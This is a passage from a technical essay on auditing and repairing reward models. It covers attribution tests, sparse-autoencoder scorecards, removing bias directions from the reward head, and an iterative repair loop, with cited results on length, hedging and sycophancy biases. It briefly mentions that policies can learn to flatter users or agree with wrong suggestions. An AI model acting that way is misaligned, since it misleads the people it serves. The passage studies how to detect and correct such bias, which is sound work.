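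The contributions didn't predict the effects of the swaps. The average rank correlation was −0.256 for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On one pair, the last part of the Skywork model contributed 5.60 points, the most of any part, but swapping it had almost no effect. Swapping the first part of the same kind changed the score by 30.31 points. These results come from only three pairs per model, so the exact correlations mean little.

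Nadaf attributes the gap to redundancy, meaning that other parts of the network compensate for a swap. Redundancy can't fully explain the result for the last part, because no later part could compensate. The last part may have contributed about the same amount to both responses, so swapping it changed little. An auditor should therefore compare entries between two responses to the same prompt instead of looking for large entries on one response.

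Names for directions can mislead too. Nadaf extracted a direction for confidence and one for hedging, and adding either to the Skywork model's activations raised its score by a similar amount. Since confidence and hedging are near opposites, the two directions probably share something that neither name describes.

Nadaf had not yet tested sparse-autoencoder features this way, so the result carries over to scorecards only by analogy. In SARM, the features feed directly into the head, and changing a feature's weight changes the score by exactly the predicted amount. But deleting one hedge from a response can alter many features at once, so the auditor still has to edit the text and score it again to find out whether the residual rewards hedging.

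### A new residual in the reconstruction error

Every scorecard leaves some of the reward unexplained. For an autoencoder added to an existing reward model, the unexplained part includes the error w·(h − ĥ) and the features that nobody can name. SARM has no reconstruction error, but some of its features are still unclear. IR³ also has a gap between the rebuilt reward and the real one. The auditor should treat all of this as a new residual and measure its share and flip rate, as with the old one.

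A small average error can hide a rare feature, just as a small variance share can. In the four-response example, an autoencoder trained on the reference policy's responses could leave out the feature that gives D its three points, and the scorecard would still look almost perfect.

Training the autoencoder on responses from the optimized policy as well makes this less likely. Shi and colleagues had little safety data, so they took a similar approach, training their autoencoder first on general text and then on the safety comparisons.

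### Removing directions from the reward head

Once an auditor finds a direction that the residual should not reward, a developer can remove it without retraining the reward model. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, collect pairs in which a reward model wrongly prefers a flawed response to a good one. The average difference between the two responses' final activations gives one direction for each kind of flaw. They then change the head's weights from w to

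w_new = w − αPw

where Pw is the part of w that lies along those directions. At α = 1, the head ignores the directions entirely. Liu and colleagues chose values between 1.10 and 2.50 for their eight reward models, so every edit went past zero and reversed the head's preference along these directions. At 2.50, the reversed preference was 1.5 times as strong as the original.

The edits worked well on the flaws they targeted. Liu and colleagues write that the good response won 21.1 percentage points more often on average, but the figures in their main table average 24.0. They also write that the other categories of flaw improved in all eight models, but the table shows small declines in three. On a separate test, RM-Bench, average scores rose for seven of the eight models, though one model's math score fell from 36.2% to 28.9%. Liu and colleagues didn't train policies on the edited rewards.

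Fein and colleagues subtract the direction from the activations instead, which has the same effect on the score when the head is linear. They get the direction from matched examples, such as hedged and direct versions of the same answer. The table gives results for one reward model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, with α = 1 and a separate edit for each bias.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Long correct solution outscores a wrong one (math) | 56.2% | 75.5% |
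| Accuracy lost when a correct answer sounds unsure | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Reward model follows a user's wrong suggestion (math) | 75.6% | 88.7% |
| Reward model follows a user's correct suggestion (math) | 96.3% | 27.6% |
| Correlation between stated confidence and correctness | 0.27 | 0.10 |

The edits for length and uncertainty succeeded, but the edit for agreement with the user made both wrong and useful agreement worse on these problems. In many of the other tests, it reduced wrong agreement but also reduced useful agreement, often by more. A single direction can't separate agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong.

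The result in the last row depends on the strength of the edit, α. With α = 0.5, the correlation for this model rose to 0.33, and with α = 1.5 it was below 0.06 in all five models. A developer should therefore try several strengths and measure the result on examples not used to define the direction. Even a well-chosen edit can shift the policy toward another bias, as the length penalty of Lamparth and colleagues seems to have done.

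### The repair loop

A direction in activation space is hard to read, so subtracting one adds another opaque correction to the reward. If the auditor can name the feature and measure it independently, the developer can move it into the explicit term instead:

1. Choose a feature φ that passed the matched-pair test and that a program or human labelers can measure.
2. Regress R_res on φ and the existing explicit features, centered within each prompt, and call φ's coefficient b.
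3. Decide on the weight a that φ should have in the total reward. It can be positive, zero or negative.
4. Add aφ to R_exp and subtract bφ from R_res.
5. Refit on fresh responses from the reference and optimized policies, measure the residual again, and look for the next feature in what is left.

If a equals b, the total reward stays the same and only the bookkeeping improves. Any other choice changes what the policy learns.

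Suppose the residual in the citation example rewards both thoroughness (ψ) and confident tone (κ), so that R_res = 0.5ψ + 0.3κ. Tone has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the other two qualities. The residual's share is then about 35%. The developer wants thorough answers and moves ψ into the explicit term at its current weight of 0.5, which reduces the residual's share to 4% without changing the reward. The developer doesn't want to reward tone, so they set its weight to zero by subtracting 0.3κ. This removes the rest of the residual but also changes the reward, so the policy will change.

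The developer should not refit the residual by retraining it freely on the original human comparisons, because the annotators preferred a confident tone and the network would learn to reward it again. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, a residual trained this way overcame an explicit formula with the wrong sign. The developer can instead freeze the corrected residual, or keep it orthogonal to κ during any further training.

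Another option is to change the comparisons. Shi and colleagues removed the comparisons that their safety features rated lowest and trained a new reward model on the rest. The new model had better safety scores. *RewardExplainer* used the six flaws it found to make new training data for three reward models. All three did better on two tests of bias and kept most of their general ability.

An explicit feature can also depend on a verifier, which helps where direction removal failed. A developer could avoid penalizing all agreement by penalizing only responses that endorse a user's answer the verifier rejects. This works for mathematics but not for matters of opinion, where no verifier exists.

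### When to stop

The loop can stop when the residual no longer changes anything the developer cares about. The most direct sign is that policies trained with and without it differ no more than policies trained with different random seeds. A sign that takes less compute to check is that moving one more feature doesn't reduce the residual's flip rate on fresh responses by more than sampling error. A variance share near zero isn't enough, because the content could have moved into an opaque grader in the explicit term.

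Auditors can also stop when they run out of ideas about what the residual rewards, but that shouldn't reassure them. If the residual still reverses many rankings and nobody can name what it rewards, the developer should cap or remove it.

To show that a repair helped, the developer needs to compare the policies before and after the change on quality, the targeted behavior, and other biases. Lamparth and colleagues recommend this test for any bias fix.

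The published repairs meet this standard only in part. *RewardExplainer* and Liu and colleagues tested their edited reward models on fixed pairs. Fein and colleagues went further by using the edited reward to choose the best of 64 responses, though only for their length correction. Beigi and colleagues came closest, because they retrained the policies and measured quality, length and refusals. But their main comparison doesn't include confidence or sycophancy, so a repair that made the policy more flattering could still have counted as a success.
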